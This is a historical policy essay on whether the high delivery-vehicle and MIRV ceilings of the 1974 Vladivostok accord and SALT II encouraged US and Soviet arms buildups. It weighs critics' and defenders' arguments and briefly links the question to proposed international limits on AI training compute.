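# Whether high arms ceilings licensed buildups: the Vladivostok accord, SALT II and the lesson for AI compute limits

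## What the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 and 1979

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), held between 1969 and 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to cap the long-range nuclear weapons that each could use against the other's territory. On offensive weapons, the talks produced an Interim Agreement in May 1972, a framework that President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev settled near Vladivostok in November 1974, and the SALT II treaty, which Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed in Vienna in June 1979. The Vladivostok accord and SALT II each limited both countries to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers apiece, with lower limits within that total for missiles carrying several warheads.

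Critics said that ceilings this high licensed a buildup, because they made growth beneath them legitimate and easier to defend in budget debates. Whether they were right matters for AI policy too. If governments agreed on an international ceiling on training compute (the total arithmetic used to train an AI model) and set it well above current use, developers and states might build up to it in the same way.

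### Launchers, warheads and throw weight

Both agreements counted delivery vehicles, meaning land-based missile launchers, submarine missile launchers and heavy bombers. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is fired from land. The treaty text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, sets its minimum range at 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the two mainlands. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is fired from a tube in a submarine's hull. For both types, the negotiators counted silos and tubes rather than missiles because each country checked on the other mainly by satellite. A satellite can see a silo or a submarine under construction, but it can't see a missile stored in a warehouse.

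The number of launchers is a good guide to destructive power only when each missile carries one warhead. By the early 1970s the United States had multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, and the Soviet Union was developing them. A MIRVed missile lifts a small manoeuvring platform that releases several warheads, each towards its own target. This makes striking first more advantageous. If both sides have equal numbers of single-warhead missiles, an attacker must use at least one missile for each silo it hopes to destroy, so it gains nothing by the exchange. If each missile carries ten warheads, and the attacker aims two at each silo to be safe, one missile can destroy five silos. *SALT II*, a history from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's Historical Office, describes this incentive to strike first as the main worry of Pentagon officials during the talks.

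A missile's throw weight determines how many warheads it can carry and how large they can be. The treaty defines throw weight as the combined weight of the warheads in their reentry vehicles, the mechanism that dispenses them and any decoys or other aids for getting past defences. American designers had chosen small solid-fuel missiles and Soviet designers large liquid-fuel ones. As a result, the Soviet Union led by about two to one in missile throw weight, according to *SALT Fact Sheet* (Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, 1974), a White House document that two National Security Council officials prepared after Vladivostok. The two countries' totals were roughly equal when bombers were included. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, thought that the missile figure was the one that mattered, because accurate MIRVs on such large missiles could destroy most of the American silos. He wanted throw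 weight counted in judging "essential equivalence", his standard that American strategic forces should be, and should look, roughly equal to the Soviet ones.

### The unequal limits of 1972

The Interim Agreement was meant to last five years and was closer to a freeze than to a negotiated balance. Neither side could start new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, which left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The protocol in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) allowed the United States up to 710 submarine launch tubes and the Soviet Union up to 950.

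Those submarine limits were above the two countries' starting levels of 656 and 740, but each extra tube had to replace an older launcher. The United States could go from 656 to 710 only by giving up 54 old ICBM launchers (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Its total was therefore 1,710 missile launchers either way. Under the same rule, the Soviet total was about 2,350, roughly 650 more than the American total.

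American negotiators accepted the gap because the agreement did not limit bombers, warheads, MIRVs or accuracy, and the United States led in all of them. Soviet negotiators defended the gap by arguing that their larger submarine allowance only partly made up for the submarines of America's NATO allies and for American bases abroad. The American delegation rejected this claim twice.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, thought this was a bad trade. The agreement permitted modernization, so a technological lead could shrink, while a numerical deficit written into a treaty would remain. He proposed an amendment to the resolution approving the agreement, asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to levels "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September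 1972, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*. The Nixon administration supported the amendment. The Baltimore Sun thought this was an odd way for the administration to defend its own agreement, in an editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972).

Jackson's definition of equality shifted somewhat during the debate. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, collected the senator's statements in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009). On 3 August Jackson asked for the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. By 14 August he was saying that there was "no substitute for equal numbers of launchers", with an allowance for throw weight, and in September he included bombers. The amendment was a request and did not legally bind the president, but a SALT II treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, so no administration could easily ignore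 the amendment. Henry Kissinger, who led the negotiations for both Nixon and Ford, told Ford in October 1974 that a Soviet lead of 200 launchers would not matter militarily, but that the United States had to insist on equal numbers anyway because of the political reaction at home.

The amendment did not set the level of the equal limits. The two countries could reach equality through Soviet reductions, or through a ceiling near the Soviet level that allowed the United States to add weapons.

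### The Vladivostok terms

Ford and Brezhnev met on 23 and 24 November 1974 and agreed on a ceiling close to the Soviet level, after several weeks of bargaining over the number. The joint statement that the White House (1974) released that evening gave no figures at all, only "a certain agreed aggregate number" for each category. The figures were in a secret note that Kissinger handed to the Soviet ambassador on 10 December, which the Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire* reproduces. Its main provisions were these:

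- Each side could have up to 2,400 delivery vehicles, in whatever mix of ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers it liked, except that neither could build new land-based ICBM launchers.
- Within that total, each side could have up to 1,320 ICBMs and SLBMs with MIRVs.
- The limits would run from October 1977, when the Interim Agreement expired, to the end of 1985.
- Both sides could modernize and replace their weapons.
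- Talks on further limits and "possible reductions" would start no later than 1980–81.

The 2,400 is the aggregate ceiling, and the 1,320 is a sub-limit, a lower limit on one category within the aggregate. Each side would be "entitled to" a number of delivery vehicles not exceeding 2,400, and the public statement used "entitled to have" for both limits. This is ordinary diplomatic language for an upper bound and shouldn't be given much weight, but a critic could understandably read it as permission.

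The accord did not directly limit throw weight or the total number of warheads. Its cap of 1,320 MIRVed missiles limited warheads only indirectly, because a missile with ten warheads counted the same as one with three. The accord also carried over the 1972 ban on converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, which kept the number of very large Soviet missiles from growing. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt pointed out that the United States was also free to catch up by deploying a new ICBM with three times the throw weight of its existing Minuteman missile, which it could do without enlarging the silos.

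### How far the ceilings stood from existing forces

In December 1974 the White House estimated that the United States had about 2,300 delivery vehicles and the Soviet Union about 2,500. The aggregate ceiling was 2,400, so the United States had headroom (the distance between what a party has and what a ceiling allows) of about 100, or 4 per cent, while the Soviet Union would have to dismantle about 100. On these figures the ceiling was high in absolute terms but fairly close to what each side already had.

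There are two reasons not to stop at that comparison. One is that the American figure depends on how one treats old bombers. The interagency panel that worked out American positions for the talks in 1972, with Kissinger in the chair, took 2,200 as the current American level, according to the OSD Historical Office, and counts of operational forces can run much lower. A note on force data from the Federation of American Scientists explains that its bomber figures leave out several hundred B-52s in storage at an air base in Arizona, although these counted under the treaty. An aircraft in the desert took up a place under the ceiling while adding little to American striking power. Retiring it would free the place for a new missile or bomber, so the United States had more scope for useful additions than a headroom of 100 suggests. (The fact sheet itself expected the United States to retire several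 hundred old delivery vehicles as new ones arrived.)

The MIRV sub-limit is the other reason, because both sides were well below it. Even in June 1979, nearly five years later, the United States declared 1,046 launchers for MIRVed missiles and the Soviet Union 752, against the 1,320 that Vladivostok would have allowed. If the accord licensed a buildup, it is much more likely to be found in MIRVed missiles and their warheads than in the total of 2,400.

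### The SALT II treaty

The two sides took until 1979 to turn the framework into a treaty, mostly because they disagreed over cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber. The treaty initially kept the aggregate ceiling at 2,400, but it was to fall to 2,250 from 1 January 1981, with dismantling complete by the end of that year. The treaty also replaced the single MIRV sub-limit with three nested ones. The table compares these limits with the forces each side declared on the day of signature, with totals summed from the categories in the declarations.

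| What the limit covered | Limit | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All delivery vehicles | 2,400, then 2,250 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| MIRVed missiles plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| MIRVed missiles, on land and at sea | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 608 |

Under SALT II's nested limits, a country that deployed the full 820 MIRVed ICBMs could have at most 380 MIRVed missiles on submarines, for a total of 1,200. It could then equip 120 bombers with cruise missiles (small pilotless aircraft that carry a warhead) before reaching the limit of 1,320. For each additional bomber of this kind, it would have to give up one MIRVed missile. The Vladivostok accord had also set a limit of 1,320, but for MIRVed missiles alone. SALT II counted these bombers under the same limit and allowed 120 fewer MIRVed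 missiles.

The aggregate limits would have required modest cuts. The Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 delivery vehicles to reach 2,250, and the United States 33.

SALT II also set some limits on warheads, which the Vladivostok accord had not. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested on that type. The Soviet Union could therefore put up to ten on the SS-18, its largest missile, six on the SS-19 and four on the SS-17. The United States had tested its Minuteman III with seven warheads but had deployed it with no more than three, and it agreed not to exceed three. Each country could introduce one new type of light ICBM, with at most ten warheads, and no submarine-launched missile could carry more than fourteen.

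The treaty separately froze the number of heavy missile launchers by barring new fixed ICBM launchers, the conversion of light launchers into heavy ones, and mobile launchers for heavy missiles. This held the Soviet Union to the 308 launchers for modern heavy ICBMs that it already had, while the United States had no comparable missile and could not build one. The limits on warheads per missile mattered a great deal because 308 heavy missiles with ten warheads each would deliver 3,080 warheads while using less than 13 per cent of the 2,400 places.

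SALT II was looser on bombers than one reading of the 1974 text. The aide-mémoire counted each air-to-surface missile with a range over 600 kilometres as a delivery vehicle, so a bomber carrying twenty would count as twenty. American officials maintained that the clause covered only ballistic missiles. SALT II in effect adopted their reading and counted a bomber with twenty cruise missiles once. It limited existing bomber types to twenty cruise missiles each, and the average across each side's cruise-missile bombers to twenty-eight.

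### A treaty that neither side ratified

Carter sent SALT II to the Senate four days after signing it. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate's majority leader to put off the debate, and the Senate never voted on the treaty. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter then announced that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement.

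President Ronald Reagan had called the treaty an unequal bargain, and he confirmed its rejection after taking office. But he too promised not to "undercut" its terms if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint, even as he began what the Congressional Research Service (1982) described as a substantial arms buildup. This informal observance lasted until 1986. On 26 May 1986 Reagan, citing Soviet violations, said that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat and no longer on the SALT limits. The United States exceeded one of those limits that November.

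For most of this period, the ceilings were political commitments without legal force, which makes their effect harder to measure. The deadline for getting down to 2,400 was counted from the treaty's entry into force, which never happened. A government that stayed under a limit in 1983 may have done so out of restraint, because it lacked money, or because it had no plans to go higher.

### Three claims to test

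"The ceilings licensed a buildup" is really three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. Planners adopted the ceilings as targets. A planning target, in this sense, is a limit that planners treat as the level they ought to reach. The evidence would be force plans, budget requests and minutes of meetings, preferably from both before and after November 1974.
2. Forces rose to the ceilings. This is a matter of counting launchers year by year against each limit, with some care over bombers in storage.
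3. Forces would have been smaller otherwise. This requires a comparison with something that did not happen, either a lower ceiling or no agreement at all.

Whether planners aimed for the ceilings, whether forces grew toward them, and whether the ceilings caused that growth are separate questions. Planners might have aimed for 1,320 MIRVed systems and failed to get the money. Or forces might have grown toward the limits through programmes that the armed services had settled before Vladivostok, in which case the ceiling would match the outcome without having caused it. The question of cause matters most for anyone designing a new ceiling, and it is also the hardest to answer. The answer may well differ between the two countries, since the limit of 2,400 left the United States room to add about 100 systems but required the Soviet Union to give up about 100 launchers.

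## The case that the ceilings licensed a buildup

Every limit leaves some building lawful, so critics of SALT had to show more than that the two countries went on building under it. Their charge was that the ceilings led to weapons that the two governments would not otherwise have bought. People who disagreed about almost everything else to do with the Soviet Union made this charge, and they had several causes in mind. Four are worth separating:

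- An equal ceiling can make a government feel obliged to match it.
- A ceiling can make the programmes beneath it easier to defend.
- Limits can push effort into whatever the treaty does not count.
- A president who wants an agreement may promise new weapons in return for support.

### Two camps with one complaint

Within two weeks of the Vladivostok meeting, critics led by Senator Jackson were attacking the ceiling of 2,400 as too high, and Jackson wanted Congress to send the agreement back for renegotiation (NZPA-Reuter, *Nuclear treaty support sought*, 8 December 1974). Jackson had wanted lower numbers before the summit too. He wrote to Nixon about the talks in January 1974, and Nixon replied that he shared the senator's hope for equivalence "at reduced levels of forces" (*Letter From President Nixon to Senator Henry Jackson*). Vladivostok set equal numbers but required hardly any reductions,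 so Jackson could fairly say it gave him half of what he had asked for.

Other defence-minded critics made the same point. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II: The Basic Arguments* (1979) collected their statements beside the Carter administration's. Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate SALT I, called the limits "so high as to have nothing to do with effective arms control". Edward Rowny, a retired general, told the Senate that the treaty did not really restrain the Soviet buildup and that the United States would therefore lose essential equivalence. Senator Jake Garn, a Utah Republican, said in a televised debate that the pact legalised a new arms race, according to The Press' *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates* (1979).

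Supporters of arms control said much the same. Herbert Scoville, a former official of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control* (1977) that such agreements had rarely limited nuclear arms and had often fuelled the competition. Alva Myrdal, who had led Sweden's delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks, stated her view in the subtitle of her 1976 book, *The Game of Disarmament: How the United States and Russia Run the Arms Race*.

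In March 1979 this discontent began to threaten the treaty. Senators Mark Hatfield, George McGovern and William Proxmire warned on the Senate floor that they might not support SALT II. They complained that the talks had done little about offensive weapons, and they objected to new spending on the MX, a planned land-based missile with ten warheads. *Both Hawks and Doves Should Insist on Reductions of MIRVed ICBMs*, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reported that cuts in land-based missiles deep enough to make the MX unnecessary might win back some or all of the three senators. The arms control community was also divided. FAS told its members that ten of its own sponsors had written to the New York Times to urge uncritical support for the treaty, and that they had criticized its director, Jeremy Stone, for considering a delay.

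Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat from New York, did not fit easily into either camp. He served on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which had to judge whether the United States could detect Soviet cheating. In *Reflections: The SALT Process* (1979), an essay for the New Yorker, he recalled losing interest in that question during the hearings because the permitted increases were so large that a little cheating would hardly matter. He wrote that both countries were racing ahead and "using the treaty as an argument for doing so".

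The camps differed over the remedy, though the same analysis could support either one. Arms control supporters wanted lower numbers and limits on accuracy, warheads per missile and testing. The defence-minded critics cared most about the large Soviet missiles, and some of them also wanted bigger American programmes. In *Vladivostok and Beyond*, a 1975 law review article, Firmage and Henry calculated that the Soviet Union could go from 1,410 warheads on its silo-based missiles to 6,700 or more by 1985 without breaking the accord. The United States could respond by building larger missiles of its own, or by reopening the accord and phasing out land-based missiles on both sides. Firmage and Henry preferred the phase-out, but a supporter of Jackson could have accepted their analysis and chosen to build.

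### Sloss's three schools of critics

Leon Sloss, a State Department official on leave at a Washington research centre, gave a more careful account of who was complaining and why. He wrote the text of his monograph (Sloss (1978), in *SALT Two*) in the weeks after Vladivostok, despite its later date. He distinguished three schools.

One school favoured arms control as a way to ease political tension but doubted that this agreement would curb arms. Its members worried most about competition within the limits. Another school doubted that arms agreements improve relations at all. Its members expected the Soviet Union to gain an edge from its larger missiles, and they also thought that limits this high would encourage competition. The third school rejected the usual picture of an arms race, in which each side builds weapons in response to the other's. Its members doubted that the accord would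 either restrain or stimulate competition, and they objected mainly to the hasty negotiation and the administration's claims for the result.

Critics who rejected the arms-race model faulted Vladivostok but did not accept the charge that its ceilings licensed a buildup. If they were right, both governments were building for reasons of their own, and the height of the ceiling made little difference. Sloss leaned partly toward this view. He suspected that the United States could have obtained lower limits, but he thought that even limits 25 per cent lower, or about 1,800 delivery vehicles, would have changed little strategically.

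He did not expect the schools to combine against the agreement, because supporters of arms control would probably accept what they could get and avoid a quarrel with Moscow. But most of the critics wanted early talks on reductions. Sloss partly credited their pressure for a reported change in the aide-mémoire that allowed such talks to start sooner.

### The duty to match an equal ceiling

An equal ceiling puts pressure on whichever side starts below it. Suppose each country may have 2,400 delivery vehicles and one already has that many. The other may stay below the limit, but its leaders must then explain why they accept fewer weapons than they agreed to let the adversary keep. Before the agreement they could say their force was large enough for its purposes, but now a smaller force looks like a shortfall because the ceiling has become an official measure of equality.

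Sloss listed this first among the main criticisms. He counted 2,147 American delivery vehicles, fewer than the White House did, and estimated that the United States could add about 250. If it also replaced 200 obsolete bombers and 214 old missiles, it could deploy about 665 new systems over the ten years of the agreement and stay within the limit.

Moynihan explained the politics by imagining that the Soviet Union began to build a fleet in the Caribbean. A president who protested could still refuse when American admirals asked for a fleet in the Baltic, but if he had agreed to the Soviet fleet he could not, because he would seem to care more for the other side's admirals than for his own. On this account, consenting to Soviet growth obliges the United States to build too, whether or not anyone thinks the extra weapons useful.

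The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped found the theory of arms control, thought SALT's categories made the problem worse. In "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" (winter 1985–86, reprinted in Foreign Affairs' *A New Cold War?*, 2018), he argued that negotiators before 1972 had asked what kinds of weapon made a first strike tempting, but had since mostly compared numbers within fixed categories such as land-based and sea-based missiles. He wrote that the limits on MIRVed missiles "invite building up to those limits".

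Schelling's main example was the report of a presidential commission on the MX missile, chaired by Brent Scowcroft. The commission apparently saw little military value in the missile, but it recommended buying 100 to show that the United States would not tolerate a deficiency in large land-based missiles. Schelling thought that more Trident missile submarines would have shown the same resolve, and an enemy couldn't target them. The commission seems not to have considered them, and he blamed the habit of matching forces category by category. But this is his reading of the commission's motives, and the commission sat after SALT II had failed in the Senate. The example therefore shows, at most, a habit of mind that the treaties encouraged.

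Some evidence counts against a duty to match, at least for the total of 2,400. The historian John Lewis Gaddis wrote, in an essay of 1983–84 in the same Foreign Affairs collection, that the American military "had never sought" the programmes needed to reach equal numbers and that Congress would never have authorized them. If he was right, Jackson's amendment obliged the government to negotiate for equal numbers much more than it obliged it to build them. A government can also raise its total without building new weapons. Sloss thought that the United States could do so in the late 1970s only by keeping old bombers and submarine missiles in service, which would make the numbers equal while adding little to the competition.

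If the duty to match was real, American plans made after November 1974 should include launchers justified mainly by the ceiling or by the Soviet numbers under it. If the American force instead stayed below 2,400 for years while officials called it adequate, that would be strong evidence against the idea. On the Soviet side, the idea can apply only to MIRVed missiles, since the Soviet total was already above the limit. Even there, Sloss thought the accord might lead Soviet leaders to slow down, because it gave them the prestige of recognized parity in MIRVed launchers years before they could build them.

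### Legitimacy for programmes beneath the ceiling

A ceiling may also help programmes that a government already wants. Opponents of a new missile can call it provocative, but if a treaty allows it, its defenders can answer that both governments have accepted weapons of this kind, and legislators who support the treaty are in a weak position to object. Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, pressed Congress in 1972 to fund programmes that SALT I permitted, among them the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Carter made a similar case for the MX in June 1979. Richard Barnet, another former arms control official, wrote that September that SALT II "ratifies the huge weapons-acquisition programs both are pushing", in a Washington Post article that Moynihan quoted.

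The Soviet Union had deployed no MIRVs when Ford and Brezhnev met, and Scoville thought the limit of 1,320 only authorized the programme the Soviets were about to carry out. In his view, the United States had failed to get MIRVs banned and had now endorsed them.

An agreement can take away one side's grounds for complaint about what the other builds, though "authorize" is too strong a word for this if it implies that Soviet leaders were waiting for American permission. After SALT I, the Soviet Union began replacing a medium-sized missile, the SS-11, with the much larger SS-19. When American diplomats raised the matter, Soviet officials answered, correctly as Moynihan noted, that nothing in the agreement prevented it.

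According to Sloss, the United States planned to have 550 MIRVed Minuteman missiles, 496 Poseidon missiles on existing submarines and 240 missiles on ten new Trident submarines. The total of 1,286 was 34 below the limit of 1,320, and Sloss concluded that the limit appeared designed to accommodate American plans.

This supports the critics who said that the accord ratified existing programmes. It also weakens the claim that the accord caused those programmes, because the plans came first. A ceiling set to fit existing plans can add weapons only by protecting those plans from later cuts. Evidence of that effect would come from budget fights in which defenders of a troubled programme saved it by pointing to the limit.

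The years after SALT I seem to offer little support for this argument. Gaddis found that Congress seriously delayed the strategic programmes that Nixon and Kissinger had meant to accompany the agreement. Defence spending fell from 44 per cent of the federal budget in 1969 to 24 per cent in 1977. Much of that fall reflects the end of the Vietnam War and is weak evidence about missile spending, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that an arms agreement made money easy to get.

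To reach 1,320 MIRVed missiles in eleven years, the Soviet Union would have to add about 120 a year. Sloss compared this with a peak of 250 to 300 missiles a year in an earlier Soviet buildup. He judged that the limit would hold the Soviet Union below its theoretical capacity but leave room for a very large programme, so both defenders and critics of the accord could cite him.

### Effort that moves to what is not counted

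Limits on one kind of weapon free money, factories and engineers for others. In a passage that the Heritage Foundation reprinted, Eugene Rostow, a law professor and former under-secretary of state, argued that limits on quantity would turn Soviet effort towards quality, and that matching better weapons would cost the United States about as much as matching more of them. Nixon had similarly concluded in June 1972 that the United States must go ahead wherever the Interim Agreement did not apply, because Brezhnev had told him that the Soviet Union would.

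The physicist Richard Garwin told a House committee in February 1979, in testimony that FAS printed, that a limit of roughly 800 MIRVed ICBMs gave every incentive to make the MX as large as possible, with ten or eleven warheads. When a treaty limits launchers, designers will want to get as much as they can out of each one. This incentive exists at any ceiling, and it should be stronger at a low one because fewer launchers are allowed. Diversion is therefore a better argument against using launchers as the unit of limitation than against setting the limit high.

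Scoville's examples have clear dates. The United States had had no strategic cruise missile programme since the mid-1950s. Laird started one for submarines immediately after the 1972 agreement, which did not mention such missiles. In a related case, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, but only from the end of March 1976. By Scoville's count, the United States carried out three tests of that size in the three years before the treaty and fifteen in the twenty months or so before the ban took effect, a rise from one a year to about nine. The United States brought this testing forward to a period that the limit did not cover.

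Schelling thought a better choice of unit could remove much of this problem, and he recalled a proposal that Glenn Kent, an American air force officer, had published in 1963. Kent wanted to limit the total area a country's warheads could destroy. The area a warhead destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its yield, so a one-eighth-megaton warhead destroys a quarter of the area that a one-megaton warhead does, since (1/8)^(2/3) = 1/4. A country could therefore trade one large warhead for four small ones without using more of its allowance.

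Kent hoped that each side would spread small warheads over many missiles, which would make its force harder to destroy without adding to its ability to strike first. He also calculated that a missile's volume would track the index closely, so an observer could check compliance from a distance. Schelling conceded that the formula was somewhat out of date by 1985, but he wanted to revive Kent's question of what one would choose to limit if one could limit anything.

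Confirming diversion would require programmes that began after a limit took effect and that officials justified on the grounds that the limit did not cover them. The submarine cruise missile is a good candidate, but MIRVs are a poor one because, as Sloss observed, the United States had decided in the late 1960s to add warheads instead of delivery vehicles, before any limit on either existed. The later growth in warheads therefore cannot all be diversion. Stone argued more generally in 1979 Senate testimony, summarized in FAS (1979), that agreements on offensive weapons restricted military characteristics only after they had saturated, meaning that neither side wanted much more of them. If launchers had saturated by 1972, the effort had already moved elsewhere, and the ceilings did not cause the shift.

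### New weapons as the price of agreement

The remaining mechanism works through the bargaining. It has two forms, depending on whom the new weapons are meant to persuade.

A bargaining chip is a weapon that a government develops, or says it is developing, to trade it away. Kissinger gave an example in December 1974, when he said that if Congress wanted to reopen the Vladivostok agreement, it should also vote up to $10 billion for new arms, because the Soviet Union would otherwise have no incentive to accept lower ceilings. By his reasoning, the United States would have had to fund a buildup to negotiate lower ceilings.

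Bargaining chips are hard to trade away, because a programme real enough to worry the adversary also acquires supporters at home. Scoville's main example was the MIRV. After the 1972 treaty on missile defences removed the original reason for American MIRVs, the Pentagon defended them as a bargaining chip for getting Soviet MIRVs banned. The United States deployed its own, the Soviet Union then refused to give up the same technology, and the two sides settled on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed missiles each. In Scoville's account, the buildup came first and produced the high ceiling.

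In *The bargaining chip theory*, a 1982 article in The Christian Science Monitor, a former negotiator wrote that supporters of virtually every strategic programme of the SALT decade had at some time called it a bargaining chip, and that the United States had deployed all of these programmes in quantity except missile defences. Political scientists were by then studying the practice as a subject of its own, as in *The bargaining chip and SALT* (Bresler and Gray, 1977).

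Schelling gave an example in which the chance of an agreement is 10 per cent without the MX and 30 per cent with it, a difference he thought implausibly large. Even then, buying the missile could be a bad bargain if the country doesn't want it for its own sake, because in seven cases out of ten the country would end up with the missile and no agreement.

Administrations also approve weapons to win over doubters at home. Moynihan said that after each agreement with Moscow, the administration had to negotiate a second one with its own military. Walking past the hull of the first Trident submarine in 1977, he asked James Schlesinger why the country had built something so large. Schlesinger, who had been secretary of defense while the programme was getting under way, told him it was the price of SALT I. Scoville wrote that Nixon had reportedly speeded up Trident to get the Joint Chiefs of Staff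 to accept the 1972 agreements.

FAS thought the same thing was happening with the MX. In early 1979 the administration moved the missile into full-scale development before deciding how to base it, which FAS attributed to pressure to placate undecided senators who leaned towards the hawks. Stone blamed the two-thirds rule, which lets a minority of senators demand a great deal for their votes. The senators' demands also conflicted, since the MX might win over a hawkish senator but McGovern, Hatfield and Proxmire gave it as a reason for withdrawing their support. As late as 17 December 1979, Carter's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* welcomed the senators' praise for statements about his five-year defence programme.

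Good evidence of such a trade would be a dated record of a president approving a weapon he had resisted in exchange for identifiable support. Schlesinger's remark comes close for Trident, although it is one official's recollection, retold by another politician. The MX is harder to interpret. It outlived SALT II, and in 1985 the Reagan administration still planned to buy 50 of the missiles, which suggests that the programme had support independent of the treaty. But a programme with contractors and a budget may survive after the reason for starting it has gone.

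This mechanism is also not specific to *high* ceilings. A president who had negotiated a limit of 1,800 would have asked more of the armed services and might have had to promise them more in return.

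## The case that the ceilings held forces down, and the case that they changed little

Some defenders of the ceilings answered critics by saying the ceilings had prevented a larger buildup. Others said the agreements mostly formalized what the two governments already intended, and so did little harm or good. People often gave both answers, sometimes in a single speech, although the two imply different outcomes without an agreement.

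If a country ends up with 1,300 MIRVed missiles under the limit of 1,320, but would otherwise have built 1,700, the limit prevented 400. If it would have built 1,300 anyway, the limit changed nothing. If it would have built only 1,000, the limit added 300, as the critics say. Counting missiles alone can't settle the argument, because the country has 1,300 in every case.

### A cap on a larger buildup

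At a press conference eight days after the summit, a reporter told Ford that the pact let the nuclear buildup go ahead, and asked what that would cost. According to the White House's *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States* (1974), Ford answered that the agreement "puts a cap on future build-ups". He said that the ceilings were well below the forces otherwise expected over the next ten years, and that without them the United States would have had to spend substantially more.

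Kissinger made the argument at greater length that week, and the administration sent an edited version to editorial writers and members of Congress. In *The Vladivostok Agreement*, Kissinger (1974) asked readers to compare the ceilings with what would happen without an accord rather than with an ideal treaty. He expected the Soviets to have 8,000 or 9,000 warheads by 1985 with the accord, and 11,000 to 20,000 without it. Some critics had objected that each side could still destroy the other many times over. He replied that this would be equally true at every lower ceiling the critics had publicly suggested.

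He also claimed that fear of what the other side might do had driven the arms race, and that agreed ceilings would now govern it. Suppose, for example, that American planners expect the Soviet Union to have 1,300 MIRVed missiles in ten years but can't rule out 2,000. New missiles and submarines take years to build, so cautious planners will buy enough to cope with 2,000. Soviet planners see those purchases and make the same calculation. A limit of 1,320 that both sides can check removes the need to plan for 2,000. The United States can then safely buy less, even if the Soviet Union still builds the 1,300 it always intended.

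This part of the defence implies that a ceiling can reduce forces without making the other side change its plans. But that works only if the ceiling covers what planners fear. Pentagon officials feared for their missile silos, and the ceilings did little to reduce that danger. Kissinger himself expected silos on both sides to become vulnerable within ten years, whatever happened to throw weight, because warheads were becoming more accurate and more powerful.

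Worst-case planning also seems to have survived SALT. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Disarmament*, from American Foreign Relations, quotes the journalist Strobe Talbott on this. He complained that for more than four decades, a period that includes the SALT years, Western governments had exaggerated what the Soviet Union could do, then treated this as what it might do and prepared accordingly.

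Another argument was that equal numbers would end some old disputes. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty defended the agreement in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I* (Doty, 1975) because it removed several obstacles to a better one. These included Soviet complaints about American forward-based systems (nuclear-armed aircraft stationed within reach of Soviet territory), British and French missile submarines, and geography, as well as the American complaint about throw weight. Doty granted that the ceilings allowed most of the weapons the two sides were planning and that neither would feel the limits until its forces reached them, and he did not think the agreement amounted to "timely and visible progress".

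Donald Rumsfeld, who had succeeded Schlesinger as secretary of defense, described each side's concessions in *SALT Options Paper*, a secret Pentagon assessment he sent Ford in January 1976 (Rumsfeld, 1976). The Soviet Union had accepted an equal total and dropped its claims over forward-based systems and allied forces. The United States had accepted an equal MIRV limit and stopped asking for limits on missile throw weight and bomber payload. A high ceiling probably made this bargain easier, since neither government had to give up a long-held claim and a large part of its force at the same time.

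Doty overstated the case when he wrote that these issues had been "resolved". Rumsfeld's paper included an option to postpone the disputes over cruise missiles and the Backfire, the Soviet bomber that was holding up the treaty, but warned that this could give Soviet negotiators another argument for bringing forward-based systems into the next round. The United States had settled the throw-weight issue by giving way, which many of the treaty's American critics never accepted.

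Ford, Kissinger and Doty all thought that a cap had to come before cuts. While both forces are growing without limit, a government that agrees to cuts can't know how large the other side's force will be when its own cuts are done. Kissinger added that the difference between ceilings of 2,400, 2,200 and 2,000 was not militarily decisive, which would make it easier to negotiate a lower one later. He didn't think the two sides could have started at 2,000, for the same reason that he had told Congress to fund new arms if it wanted lower ceilings.

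The Carter administration repeated most of these arguments for SALT II and added cost estimates. In quotations collected in the Heritage Foundation's *SALT II: The Basic Arguments*, Carter said that the treaty would help define future threats and so make defence planning more effective. Leslie Gelb, a State Department official, said that SALT would not reduce current defence spending. He expected spending on strategic forces to rise by 20 to 40 per cent with an agreement and by 50 to 60 per cent without one. Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, estimated the cost of planned forces at about $50 billion up to 1985, and the cost of keeping up with a Soviet Union free of treaty limits at $60 to $80 billion.

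Gelb and Brown both measured savings against an arms race that had not happened. Their figures are therefore only as reliable as the administration's forecast of Soviet forces, which put the Soviet Union at 3,000 launchers by 1985 without a treaty.

### The critics' doubts about restraint

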